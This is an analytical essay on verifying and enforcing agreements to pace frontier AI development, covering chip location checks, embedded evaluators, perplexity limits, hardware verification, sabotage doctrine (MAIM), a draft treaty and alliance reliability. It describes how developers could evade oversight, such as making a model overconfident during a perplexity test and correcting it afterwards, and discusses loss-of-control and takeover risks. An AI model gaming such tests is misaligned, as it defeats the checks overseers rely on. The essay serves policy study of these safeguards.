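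Chips could also report their location. A chip would reply to signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from each server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device reply in the chip's place, so this method needs chips that are much harder to tamper with.

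### Reports from inside

Self-reports are the easiest source of information to obtain, and the least reliable when a company has something to hide. They are more useful if someone can check them later, because a false report is clear evidence of a breach. Even an honest company may find it hard to report promptly. Anthropic recently listed its shares on the stock market, and thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* suggests that American securities law may prevent Anthropic from publishing data on its training progress before 14 December.

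Embedded evaluators can check a company's claims against its internal records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. In an earlier review of Anthropic, METR had relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

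METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Not every evaluator has these rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

- **First tier.** Evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms.
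- **Second tier.** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.
- **Third tier.** Evaluators have similar publication rights and the access of an employee. METR is the only one so far.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that those banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure behind them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people can't audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. That is a serious problem if their task is to find any danger in any of Anthropic's models. But six people with access to the records of the company's computing clusters could probably check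 whether it has started a training run that it promised to delay, which is a much smaller task.

Excluding model architecture matters more for a pacing agreement, because a new design can make a model more capable without more computing power. Evaluators would see that the model had improved, but they might not be able to tell whether the company had found a better design or broken a rule about training. The agreement should also require evaluators to alert the other parties within a day or two, because a public report a month after a 14-day run is too late.

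Independence is also a difficulty because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. CNA also reports that METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, so that employees can raise concerns without their managers present.

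Employees can also report a breach on their own initiative. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and can test many kinds of claims. The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know. If 200 people know about a secret run and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given month, the chance of a report within a month is 63%. With 20 people, it is 10%. As AI agents take over more research, a developer will need fewer people to carry out a secret project, so whistleblowers will become a weaker safeguard while internal use becomes a bigger concern.

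### Watching from outside

Governments can look for a breach without the other side's cooperation. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 H100-class chips use roughly 140 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide from satellites or from anyone with access to the local grid's records. If the same chips were spread over twenty sites, each site would use about 7 megawatts and look like an ordinary data centre. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think countries can probably see much of one another's frontier AI development for now, because it takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

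Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but a government would usually need a spy or a hacker to learn what its chips are doing. The government may then be unable to share the proof without exposing its source. Intelligence is therefore most useful for deciding where inspectors should look.

### Using perplexity to set the limit

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would limit a property of the model itself, perplexity, instead of the computing power that goes into it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own scores as log-perplexity, the logarithm of perplexity. Lower is better, as with perplexity itself, and the last column converts the scores back into perplexity, or the number of equally likely options, assuming natural logarithms:

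| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Equally likely options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the original ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

A limit on how well a model predicts text has two advantages for detecting a breach. It accounts for better pretraining algorithms, which a limit on computing power does not. Developers also track this measure throughout pretraining, so an embedded evaluator could see a model approaching the limit and raise the alarm before it got there. Most tests of what a model can do only work later in its development.

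Labs' perplexity scores are hard to compare, and they miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki concedes. Mint's *Explained* also reports his reservations that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve, because part of any text is unpredictable.

Microsoft has shown that labs can make their scores comparable when they cooperate. It tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because both companies also divide text into the same units. But OpenAI had to give Microsoft access to the test. A less scrupulous company could train on the test or learn how to manipulate its score, which is a reason for an outside body to hold the test instead.

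The gap after pretraining is larger. thezvi observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much progress such a limit would not prevent. He compared the perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one number. At constant perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall.

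If the same holds for the leading companies' closed models, a limit on perplexity would at best cut the speed of progress roughly in half. Ivanov's margin of error runs from 35% to 75% of the normal speed, and he isn't sure the result applies to those models. Under a limit, companies would move money and researchers into the unrestricted methods, which could make progress faster than he estimates. They might also run out of improvements to make to the same base model, which would slow progress.

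The unknown minimum affects where the limits should go. GPT-4 scored 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5, and going from 0.76 to 0.68 would be an equal drop. If the minimum were 0.60, the first drop would have covered about a fifth of the remaining distance to it, and the second would cover half. Limits would therefore have to get closer together as models improved, and small measurement errors would matter more.

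A developer could also worsen its model's score on purpose. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate model, because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. For example, a model that chooses between two options, is right 90% of the time and is always 99.9% confident has a perplexity of about 2.0. A model that is right only 80% of the time, but is always 80% confident, has a lower and therefore better perplexity of 1.65. A developer could keep a capable model within a limit by making it overconfident during the test and correcting it afterwards. Evaluators would have to test the model that the developer actually uses, and compare its score with what it can do.

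OpenAI wants the milestone for going beyond the first limit to be about monitoring. Pachocki's example is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

An inspection that proves a party is keeping its promise can also show a rival what to copy or where to attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to reassure the other side without endangering the state being monitored. If no level of monitoring does both, the states keep arming even though a deal would save them both money. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where thorough inspections could have helped the country prove it had disarmed but also helped its enemies plan an attack.

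For AI, an inspector who knows where the chips are can help a rival sabotage them, and one who reads the code can pass on the methods that give a developer its lead. Suppose a developer is three months ahead and values an agreement as much as two months of its lead. It can accept an inspection that would leak one month's worth of methods, but not one that would leak all three. If its rival will trust only the more revealing inspection, the two can't reach an agreement.

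Better security can make this conflict worse. Some strategists expect countries to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher point out that this would require security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress. If Anthropic uses its delay to better protect its next model from theft, foreign governments will also find it harder to check by spying whether it has kept its promise, and they will depend more on what Anthropic chooses to show them.

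The technical answer is to let inspectors confirm one fact without learning anything else. The last column gives Scher and Thiergart's view of readiness in November 2024:

| Method | What inspectors can confirm | What stays secret | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on connections between chips | The chips can't efficiently join a large training run | Code and data | Minor changes to existing technology |
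| Location reports from chips | Roughly where a chip is | The exact site | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | The operator's register is accurate | The details of the jobs | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Guard processor beside each chip | The chip is doing the declared work | The work itself | One version possible in under two years |
| Secure enclave | A test ran on the right model | The model and the test | Basic versions soon, perhaps not secure against states |

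The guard processor could take snapshots of a chip's memory and compare them with the work that the operator declared. It could also control which other chips the chip connects to. A sealed casing would destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart find one version especially promising because engineers could add it to existing chips. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. An evaluator could use it to test a model without copying the model or showing the developer the test questions.

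Outside evaluators would need similar protection, because anyone who holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Scher and Thiergart examined methods that mostly needed years of research and development, and they thought physical access could often make up for missing technology. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on inspectors, cameras and interviews, which reveal the most. Developers in the same country might accept that from a neutral evaluator. The United States and China would find it harder to accept, which would give them a reason to start building the guard processors before they had agreed on any limit. Each would suspect a hidden back door in a device made by the other.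 One solution is to manufacture the processors in batches and let each side choose some at random to take apart before they install the rest.

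## Responding to a breach

Inspectors who find a secret training run have not stopped it. Another party has to act, and it must still want to once acting has become expensive. The available responses vary widely in speed and price:

| Response | How soon it works | Cost to whoever responds | Likelihood of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming the race | Starts in days, but catching up takes months | The shared danger returns | High |
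| Withdrawing access to shared models or research | Hours or days | Small, though the parties learn less about each other | High |
| Cutting off cloud computing | Hours or days | Lost sales | High if the cheat rents its chips |
| Cutting off new chips | Months | Lost sales, and the cheat may learn to make its own | Moderate |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Months or years | Lost trade and counter-sanctions | Low against the United States or China |
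| Covert sabotage | Days, after long preparation | Retaliation in kind | Moderate |
| Open attack | Hours | A serious risk of war | Low against a nuclear power |

These ratings are rough judgements, because states have no experience of punishing a breach of an AI agreement. The closest evidence comes from nuclear programmes. A developer acting alone can resume the race, withdraw access or, if it rents out chips, stop doing so. The other responses require government action.

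### Going back to racing

The threat to resume the race is easy to believe, because a developer whose rival is already racing usually does better by racing too. The threat can also deter. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier are monthly and the agreement is meant to last a year. A cheat gains 1 for each month the others fail to respond and loses 2 for each month after they do, so cheating pays only if the response takes more than eight months. (This assumes that the cheat hasn't built a lead that nobody can reverse.)

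Resuming the race in response to a breach punishes everyone. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 6% if three labs keep to the common pace and 75% if they race. Suppose one lab secretly gains three months. Because it controls only a third of the danger, its breach adds about 0.25% to the cumulative hazard. If the other two respond by abandoning the agreement, they do far more damage than the breach did.

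They could instead take the same three months and then return to the agreed pace. That would cancel the cheat's advantage and, on Gan's figures, raise the chance of catastrophe only from 6% to a little under 7%.

Matching a breach requires the parties to agree on the size of the head start it gave. If each side overestimates the other's last move by 20%, a three-month advantage grows to more than seven months after five rounds of retaliation, while each side believes it is only catching up. An outside evaluator should therefore determine the size of the head start.

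*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests that states might not need any further punishment. It treats the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) as a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. If leaders understand how dangerous an arms race would be, the prospect of conflict may be enough to keep them to a treaty. This follows if every government sees the danger the same way and continues to do so after elections and changes of leader. A government that thinks the danger is small could still find cheating worthwhile.

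### Cutting off chips and trade

A cloud provider can close an account the day a breach is discovered, but a government with a secret project would probably own its chips. Stopping sales of new chips wouldn't affect the ones it already has, so the 145-day training run on 100,000 chips from the previous section would finish on schedule.

Cutting off a violator's supply of new computing power takes time to have an effect. If that computing power would otherwise have doubled every six months, a complete cut-off leaves the violator with half of what it would have had after six months, and a quarter after a year. A cut-off is therefore better at preventing a second dangerous model than the first.

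Researchers at MIRI argue that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter even countries that refuse to sign an agreement. The argument is strongest for a country that buys all its chips abroad and weaker for China, which makes some of its own. A coalition without the United States would also lack Nvidia, which designs most of the best chips.

Sanctions are slower still. The United Nations Security Council first imposed them over the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran in 2006. Iran accepted limits in 2015, nine years later, which is far too long if a developer can build a decisive lead in five months. North Korea had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and never stopped its programme, as MIRI researchers concede in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,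 Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China can also veto any Security Council resolution against themselves.

It is also unclear whether any sanctions would be severe enough to deter a breach. A government that saw a 20% chance of gaining the equivalent of ten years' national income would accept sanctions costing it almost two years' income.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage can be a fast enough response to a breach, and it doesn't require anyone's consent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed that states rely on sabotage to restrain one another. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks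 because the other would destroy it in return.

On this reasoning, a state that built superintelligence first might dominate every other country, or lose control of the AI and endanger them all. Its rivals would therefore regard an attempt as a threat to their survival and wreck the project before it succeeded. Any state that expects this has little reason to try.

Under MAIM, a state has a practical reason to carry out its threat, because sabotaging a rival's AI project removes the danger. Nuclear retaliation, by contrast, comes too late to save the victim, so an enemy may doubt that it will happen.

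The proposed ladder of responses starts with spying and covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. Barnett and Scher say sabotage could include poisoning the data a model learns from or interfering with a data centre's power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to know the ladder in advance, so that they don't mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building large data centres far from cities.

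Barnett and Scher write that for any of this to deter, states need a clear red line that they can monitor and have told one another about. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out, and the threatened harm must be large enough to change its rival's mind. The threatening state must also act within the "breakout time", the time a rival needs to advance secretly past the permitted level. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says this also assumes that stopping the visible project would prevent smarter-than-human AI.

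One successful attack would not be enough to stop a project. If each attack sets the project back two months and the attackers need four months to find a new way in, the project still advances at half its normal speed. If better defences raise that to eight months, it advances at three-quarters speed. Barnett and Scher worry that the attackers could eventually run out of methods.

### Objections to MAIM

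In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney warn that the rules of engagement between states are much less clear for AI than for nuclear weapons. AI research becomes more automated gradually, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear test.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM, focuses on "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research rather than research people do with AI's help. The definition is clear enough, but a rival would struggle to apply it from outside. At OpenAI, agents already do much of the research, with people stepping in when needed, and a foreign government might not know when people were no longer needed at all. It may act too late if it waits for proof of full autonomy, but choosing an earlier line means threatening research that companies already do.

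Wildeford and Delaney also question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart. AI Frontiers answers that intelligence recursion is the most plausible route to such an advantage, since a small lead could become a large one once AI does all the research.

This disagreement affects whether the threat is credible. Suppose a leader considers domination by a rival 20 times as bad as war, and knows that an attack would stop the rival's project. If the leader sees a 2% chance that the project will lead to domination, attacking is worthwhile as long as the chance of starting a war is below 40%. If the leader puts that chance at 0.5%, the chance of war has to be below 10%. A government that doubts the power of superintelligence will rarely risk war to stop it, and its rivals may know this.

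A state could also hide its project or put it somewhere hard to attack. Barnett and Scher point out that rivals might get no warning if dangerous progress came from a small amount of extra training on an existing model. They suggest that countries could agree early to ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't think hardened sites would save a project. A state would need years to dig a shelter for 100,000 chips, and satellites could watch the work, which supports their view. But rivals would then have to attack a building site long before it posed any danger, which is harder to justify than attacking a finished project. Burying a site rules out most of the quieter ways to attack it, but doesn't fully protect it. American aircraft bombed Iran's buried Fordow enrichment plant in June 2025.

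Better computer security has a similar effect. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if AI projects become resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM will depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. The security that Anthropic and others are building to keep out thieves would therefore leave governments with only the more violent options.

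A cyberattack could also start a war by accident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret attack had compromised its systems. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so each side could overestimate its chances of winning.

AI Frontiers argues, in reply to critics, that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence anyway. An American assurance of peaceful intentions would not reassure Russia, for example. This distrust is a good reason to expect sabotage, but it doesn't show that mutual sabotage would be stable. Two countries terrified of each other's projects might attack early and repeatedly.

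Past attacks over suspected weapons programs offer limited reassurance about MAIM. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, whereas MAIM would require the United States and China, which both have them, to threaten each other.

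### What a written agreement adds

Barnett and Scher describe a "threat of sabotage" scenario that closely resembles MAIM, in which states have no agreement and hold back only because they expect rivals to interfere. Barnett and Scher prefer a "halt," in which states jointly stop frontier development and monitor one another. They rate the risk of war as high under the threat of sabotage and low under a halt.

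A halt to building superintelligence would also guard against losing control of the AI, which a promise never to seek dominance would not. Two countries that fear only each other's dominance could make that promise and then both rush to build superintelligence for the money. They would no longer have a reason to sabotage each other's projects, but the danger of losing control would remain.

States that threaten sabotage come close to a treaty if they also open their data centres to inspection and dismantle some of them. Barnett and Scher compare this to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which countries destroyed some of their own warships.

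The MIRI draft shows how an agreement might be enforced once states had signed it. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and groups of more than 16 H100-class chips outside monitored sites. At the speeds assumed in the previous section, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the training limit. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

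A country that suspected a breach would complain to the accused country, which would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation was inadequate, the council could order an inspection, and the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The council could respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or by calling for sanctions.

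The draft also allows "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. Any member may take them if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Members must normally try milder measures first, but they don't need the council's permission, because waiting for it would take too long in an emergency. A member that acts must state publicly what would make it stop, and it may not seize territory or try to overthrow a government. The council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise a member that acted without good reason.

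In return, members agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as an act of aggression. This clause is the draft's main advantage over MAIM, under which the attacked state has made no such agreement. It would also be the hardest clause for a government to honour while foreign aircraft were bombing its data centres.

A country that left the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and accept that others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

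### A breach from start to finish

Suppose a member other than the United States or China hides 100,000 chips and starts the 145-day run. The draft sets the deadlines for an explanation and for access, and the other dates below are illustrative.

| Day | Event | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The run begins | The cheating government | Members never found the hidden chips |
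| 30 | Satellite analysts notice a site using 140 megawatts | A foreign intelligence agency | It stays silent to protect a source |
| 40 | Another member complains | Its political leaders | They need the accused country's help with something else |
| 45 | An explanation is due | The accused government | It claims that the site forecasts the weather |
| 55 | The council orders an inspection | The United States and China | Either one blocks it |
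| 56 | Inspectors arrive | The accused government | It refuses entry or erases the records |
| 60 | The council finds a violation and calls for sanctions | The council, then each member | Members delay, or the sanctions take too long |
| 90 | A cyberattack sets the run back 30 days | One or more governments | The attack fails or the engineers recover quickly |
| 120 | Leaders consider bombing the site | One or more governments | They fear retaliation and hope for a deal |

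The run would now finish on day 175. It passed the treaty's limit within seven hours of starting, but that alone didn't make it dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the computing power the limit allows. Because the limit is so low, a run is clearly in violation months before it produces anything alarming.

With a million chips, the same run would take 14 days. Even if another member complained on the first day and the council voted as soon as the explanation arrived, inspectors would not enter until about day six. The council would then have about a week to do everything else.

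The response also depends on several people making the right choice. If five decisions each have a 90% chance of going the right way, the chance that all five do is 59%. A drafter can remove some of these decisions by making the early penalties automatic. For example, members could agree to stop, without a further vote, all chip shipments to a country that refuses an inspection.

Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option that their draft doesn't include. Every new chip would need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Those countries could then punish a violator by declining to renew its approvals, which takes much less nerve than a cyberattack.

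The procedure is weakest when the suspect is the United States or China. The council can order an inspection only by consensus, and the article on inspections makes no exception for a suspected member. The other superpower would have to rely on its own intelligence and then decide whether to attack. It would be in much the same position as under MAIM, except that both sides would already have agreed where the red line was.

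### Whether weaker states could deter a leader

Countries without leading AI developers could pledge to help one another against whichever superpower broke an agreement. A 2025 proposal would create such a pact among middle powers without waiting for the United States or China to join. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both thresholds, but neither would alone.

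Members of the pact would restrict trade in AI hardware and software with non-members. As a non-member's research became more dangerous, members would move together from targeted sanctions to embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

Middle powers have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to build up physical industries that complement AI, such as robots and batteries, and to keep any nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. It doesn't recommend trying to catch up with American AI.

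This leverage probably shrinks with time. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. A superpower that expected to win outright might accept even total isolation for a year or two. The pact would then depend on the threat of force, and Britain and France seem very unlikely to attack an American data centre. A pact that took effect early could apply pressure while the superpowers still cared about the lost trade.

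Each member would also be tempted to leave the sanctions to the others. Suppose 20 countries would each lose 1 unit by imposing sanctions and 10 units if a superpower built superintelligence. If sanctions by all 20 cut the chance of that happening by 40 percentage points, each country gains 4 units on average and loses 1. But one country's sanctions account for only 2 of those points, which are worth 0.2 units to it. So if the other 19 impose sanctions, it does better by 0.8 units if it stays out.

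The superpower could make staying out more attractive by approaching members one at a time. It might offer one access to its best AI models and threaten another with tariffs. The pact could impose heavy penalties on members that gave in, but doing so would also burden the remaining members.

The burden would also be uneven. If the pact blocked exports of chip-making machines, the Netherlands would lose one of its most valuable industries, while a member that made no goods the superpower needed would lose almost nothing. The other members would probably have to compensate the Dutch, and they would be wise to agree on the amount before they needed the embargo.

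## How these pledges differ from treaty alliances

The middle-power pact would work much like a treaty alliance, in which states agree in writing what each must do if a member comes under attack or goes to war. States have signed hundreds of alliances since 1815, and political scientists have counted how often the members kept their word. AI pledges have no comparable record. The alliance record may help predict whether they will be kept, depending on what kind of promise each pledge is.

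### Five kinds of promise

The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) project covers military alliance agreements signed between 1815 and 2018. Its coders distinguish five types of promise, and one treaty can contain several.

| Type | What a state promises | Nearest AI pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | To fight for a partner that comes under attack | To back a party against a rule-breaker |
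| Offence | To join a partner's war even if nobody attacked it | To pool chips with another developer and race together |
| Neutrality | To stay out of a partner's war | Not to supply a partner's rivals |
| Non-aggression | Not to attack a partner | Not to train, deploy or speed up |
| Consultation | To talk to a partner in a crisis | To report incidents, for example over a hotline |

A pledge to refrain most closely resembles a non-aggression pact, but keeping it requires a greater sacrifice in AI. A state that leaves its neighbour alone still has its army, whereas a developer that stops training loses ground to every rival outside the agreement and to any rival inside it that cheats. A promise to consult requires little sacrifice in either setting, because a party can consult every time and still keep racing.

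The clause in OpenAI's Charter about helping a safety-conscious rival has no close equivalent among the five. A neutral state stays out of a war, but it doesn't disband its army and lend its officers to a rival. States almost never promise to yield like this because they may have nobody to protect them afterwards. A company that yields is still protected by the courts, and the rival could compensate its shareholders. The promise is therefore less strange for a company than for a government, though OpenAI has not arranged any such payment.

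### Feature by feature

The next table compares two AI pledges with two agreements between states. NATO is the alliance of 32 North American and European countries. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine security assurances as it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its soil.

| | NATO | Budapest Memorandum | Anthropic's six-week delay | OpenAI's Charter clause |
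|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 32 states | Four states | One company | One company, for the benefit of an unnamed rival |
| Trigger | Armed attack on a member | A question about whether a party is keeping its commitments | None, since it began at once | Left open, with a two-year forecast as an example |
| Ratification | Under each member's constitution | No vote in the US Senate | None | None |
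| Duration and exit | Indefinite, with a year's notice to leave | No end date or exit clause | Until January at the earliest, and Anthropic can change it | No end date, and OpenAI can rewrite it |
| Joint planning and forces | Shared command and exercises | None | None with rivals | None |
| Domestic audience | Voters and legislators | Few people outside Ukraine | Staff, customers and investors | Staff and campaigners |
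| Outside enforcement | None | UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto | None | California, probably only over publication |

NATO has the firmest terms in most rows, but even its central promise lets each member choose how to respond. Under Article 5 of its founding treaty, members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, as the Belfer Center's *NATO’s Article 5 Explained* describes. Each member must then take "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include armed force. A government could send field hospitals and claim to have complied. ATOP's coders still count this kind of promise as a promise of active military support, according to QoG's *Defensive Obligation*, an entry in a Swedish data catalogue.

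Almost all of the United States' two-country defence treaties require each side only to "act to meet the common danger" under its own constitutional processes, according to Storm (2023) in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defence research establishment. The Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy finds it similarly unclear what help mutual defence treaties in the Indo-Pacific require, although the treaties have proved durable.

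Much of NATO's credibility comes from what its members have done since signing. The United States has kept as many as 193,000 soldiers in Europe. An attack there would probably kill some of them, making it hard for a president to decide that no action was necessary. AI developers could create a weaker version of this by running part of their research on one another's chips, so that none of them could easily ignore a breach that cut a partner off.

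The Budapest Memorandum lacked the backing of a treaty alliance. The law firm White & Case (2026), in a paper on security guarantees for Ukraine, calls its assurances ambiguous and not legally binding, and says they proved ineffectual when Russia violated Ukraine's territory in 2014 and 2022. Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders. Britain and the United States had mainly promised to consult, and in March 2014 their foreign ministers met Ukraine's in Paris, though Russia's declined to join them. Britain and the United States could therefore say they had kept their promises even though Ukraine lost Crimea.

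American negotiators had insisted on the English word "assurance" because "guarantee" would have suggested a military commitment like NATO's. An assurance is a state's promise about its own behavior, whereas a guarantee commits it to take on the burden of responding if someone else misbehaves. In 2022, Ukraine therefore proposed a "Kyiv Security Compact" with enforceable guarantees. It also negotiated agreements with several partners that, according to White & Case, contain tangible obligations to provide military assistance.

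By this standard, Anthropic's six-week delay is an assurance without a guarantee, because no other developer has promised to make up the loss if a rival uses the time to overtake Anthropic. A guarantee might commit the other developers to lend Anthropic computing power until it caught up.

### How often allies keep their word

Early statistical studies suggested that states joined their allies in war only about 25% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that this counted allies as unreliable for breaking promises they had never made. Many treaties apply only to particular enemies or regions, and many don't require anyone to fight. Storm gives an example from the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, where the United States had limited its duty to cases of communist aggression. The United States therefore had no duty to Pakistan under that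 treaty when Pakistan fought India in 1971, although a separate agreement between the two countries did apply.

Leeds and her colleagues compared each ally's conduct with the exact terms it had signed, and found that allies honoured their commitments 74.5% of the time in wars between 1816 and the end of the Second World War. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) used similar rules but extended the period to 2003, and the rate fell to 50%.

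Both figures are correct for the cases they cover. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found a rate of 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards, so about a third of the gap between the two studies comes from revised data on the earlier wars, and the rest comes from adding the later wars.

Storm's breakdown of their data on defence pacts gives an idea of how few cases lie behind the later figure. (The numbers of honoured pacts follow from the percentages Storm reports.)

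| Defence pacts | 1816–1944 | 1945–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Times a war tested a pact | 59 | 43 |
| Times the allies honoured it | 36 | 6 |
| Share honoured | 61% | 14% |
| Share of active pacts that a war tested | 53% | 19% |

One war can count several times, because each treaty it activates is a separate case. The Sinai war of 1956 accounts for four of the violations in the later column, and the Arab League's treaty accounts for seven across different wars. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), a newer count, puts the rate at about two-thirds over two centuries. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, particularly in alliances of more than two states, but traces the low figure for those alliances to a small number of closely related cases.

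Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count an ally as helping only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. Under this rule, their dataset lists the American commitment to Taiwan as violated in 1958, when China fired more than 470,000 shells at islands held by Taiwan. Yet the United States sent Taiwan air-to-air missiles, which helped it win several air battles, and landed artillery capable of firing nuclear shells. The US Navy also escorted Taiwanese supply boats, and Taiwan kept the islands.

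A deeper problem is that enemies don't choose which alliances to test at random. Suppose members would always honour 80 of 100 alliances and never honour the other 20. Enemies can partly tell which is which, so they attack 5% of the reliable alliances and half of the unreliable ones. A researcher who counts the results would see four alliances honoured and ten broken, and would calculate a reliability of 29% instead of 80%. NATO doesn't appear in the data because the dataset covers only wars between states, and NATO members have invoked Article 5 only once, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

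Researchers disagree about which states are the most reliable allies. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, challenged the common view that democracies are. Researchers writing for IGCC, a University of California institute, conclude that reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to renege, and much less on domestic institutions. A developer choosing partners should perhaps consider who will have the chance to cheat more than who sounds most committed to safety.

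In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that states were more likely to break a treaty if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed it. AI pledges may be vulnerable to the same problem. OpenAI, for example, has become one of the world's most valuable companies since it published its Charter.

### Whether alliances prevent attacks

A successful alliance may never have to fight, so its effect on would-be attackers matters at least as much as its record in war. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Leeds studied when one state in a pair started a military dispute with the other, using data from 1816 to 1944. Disputes were less likely if the target had an ally that had promised to defend it, and more likely if the challenger had an ally that had promised to join an attack or if outside powers had promised to stay out.

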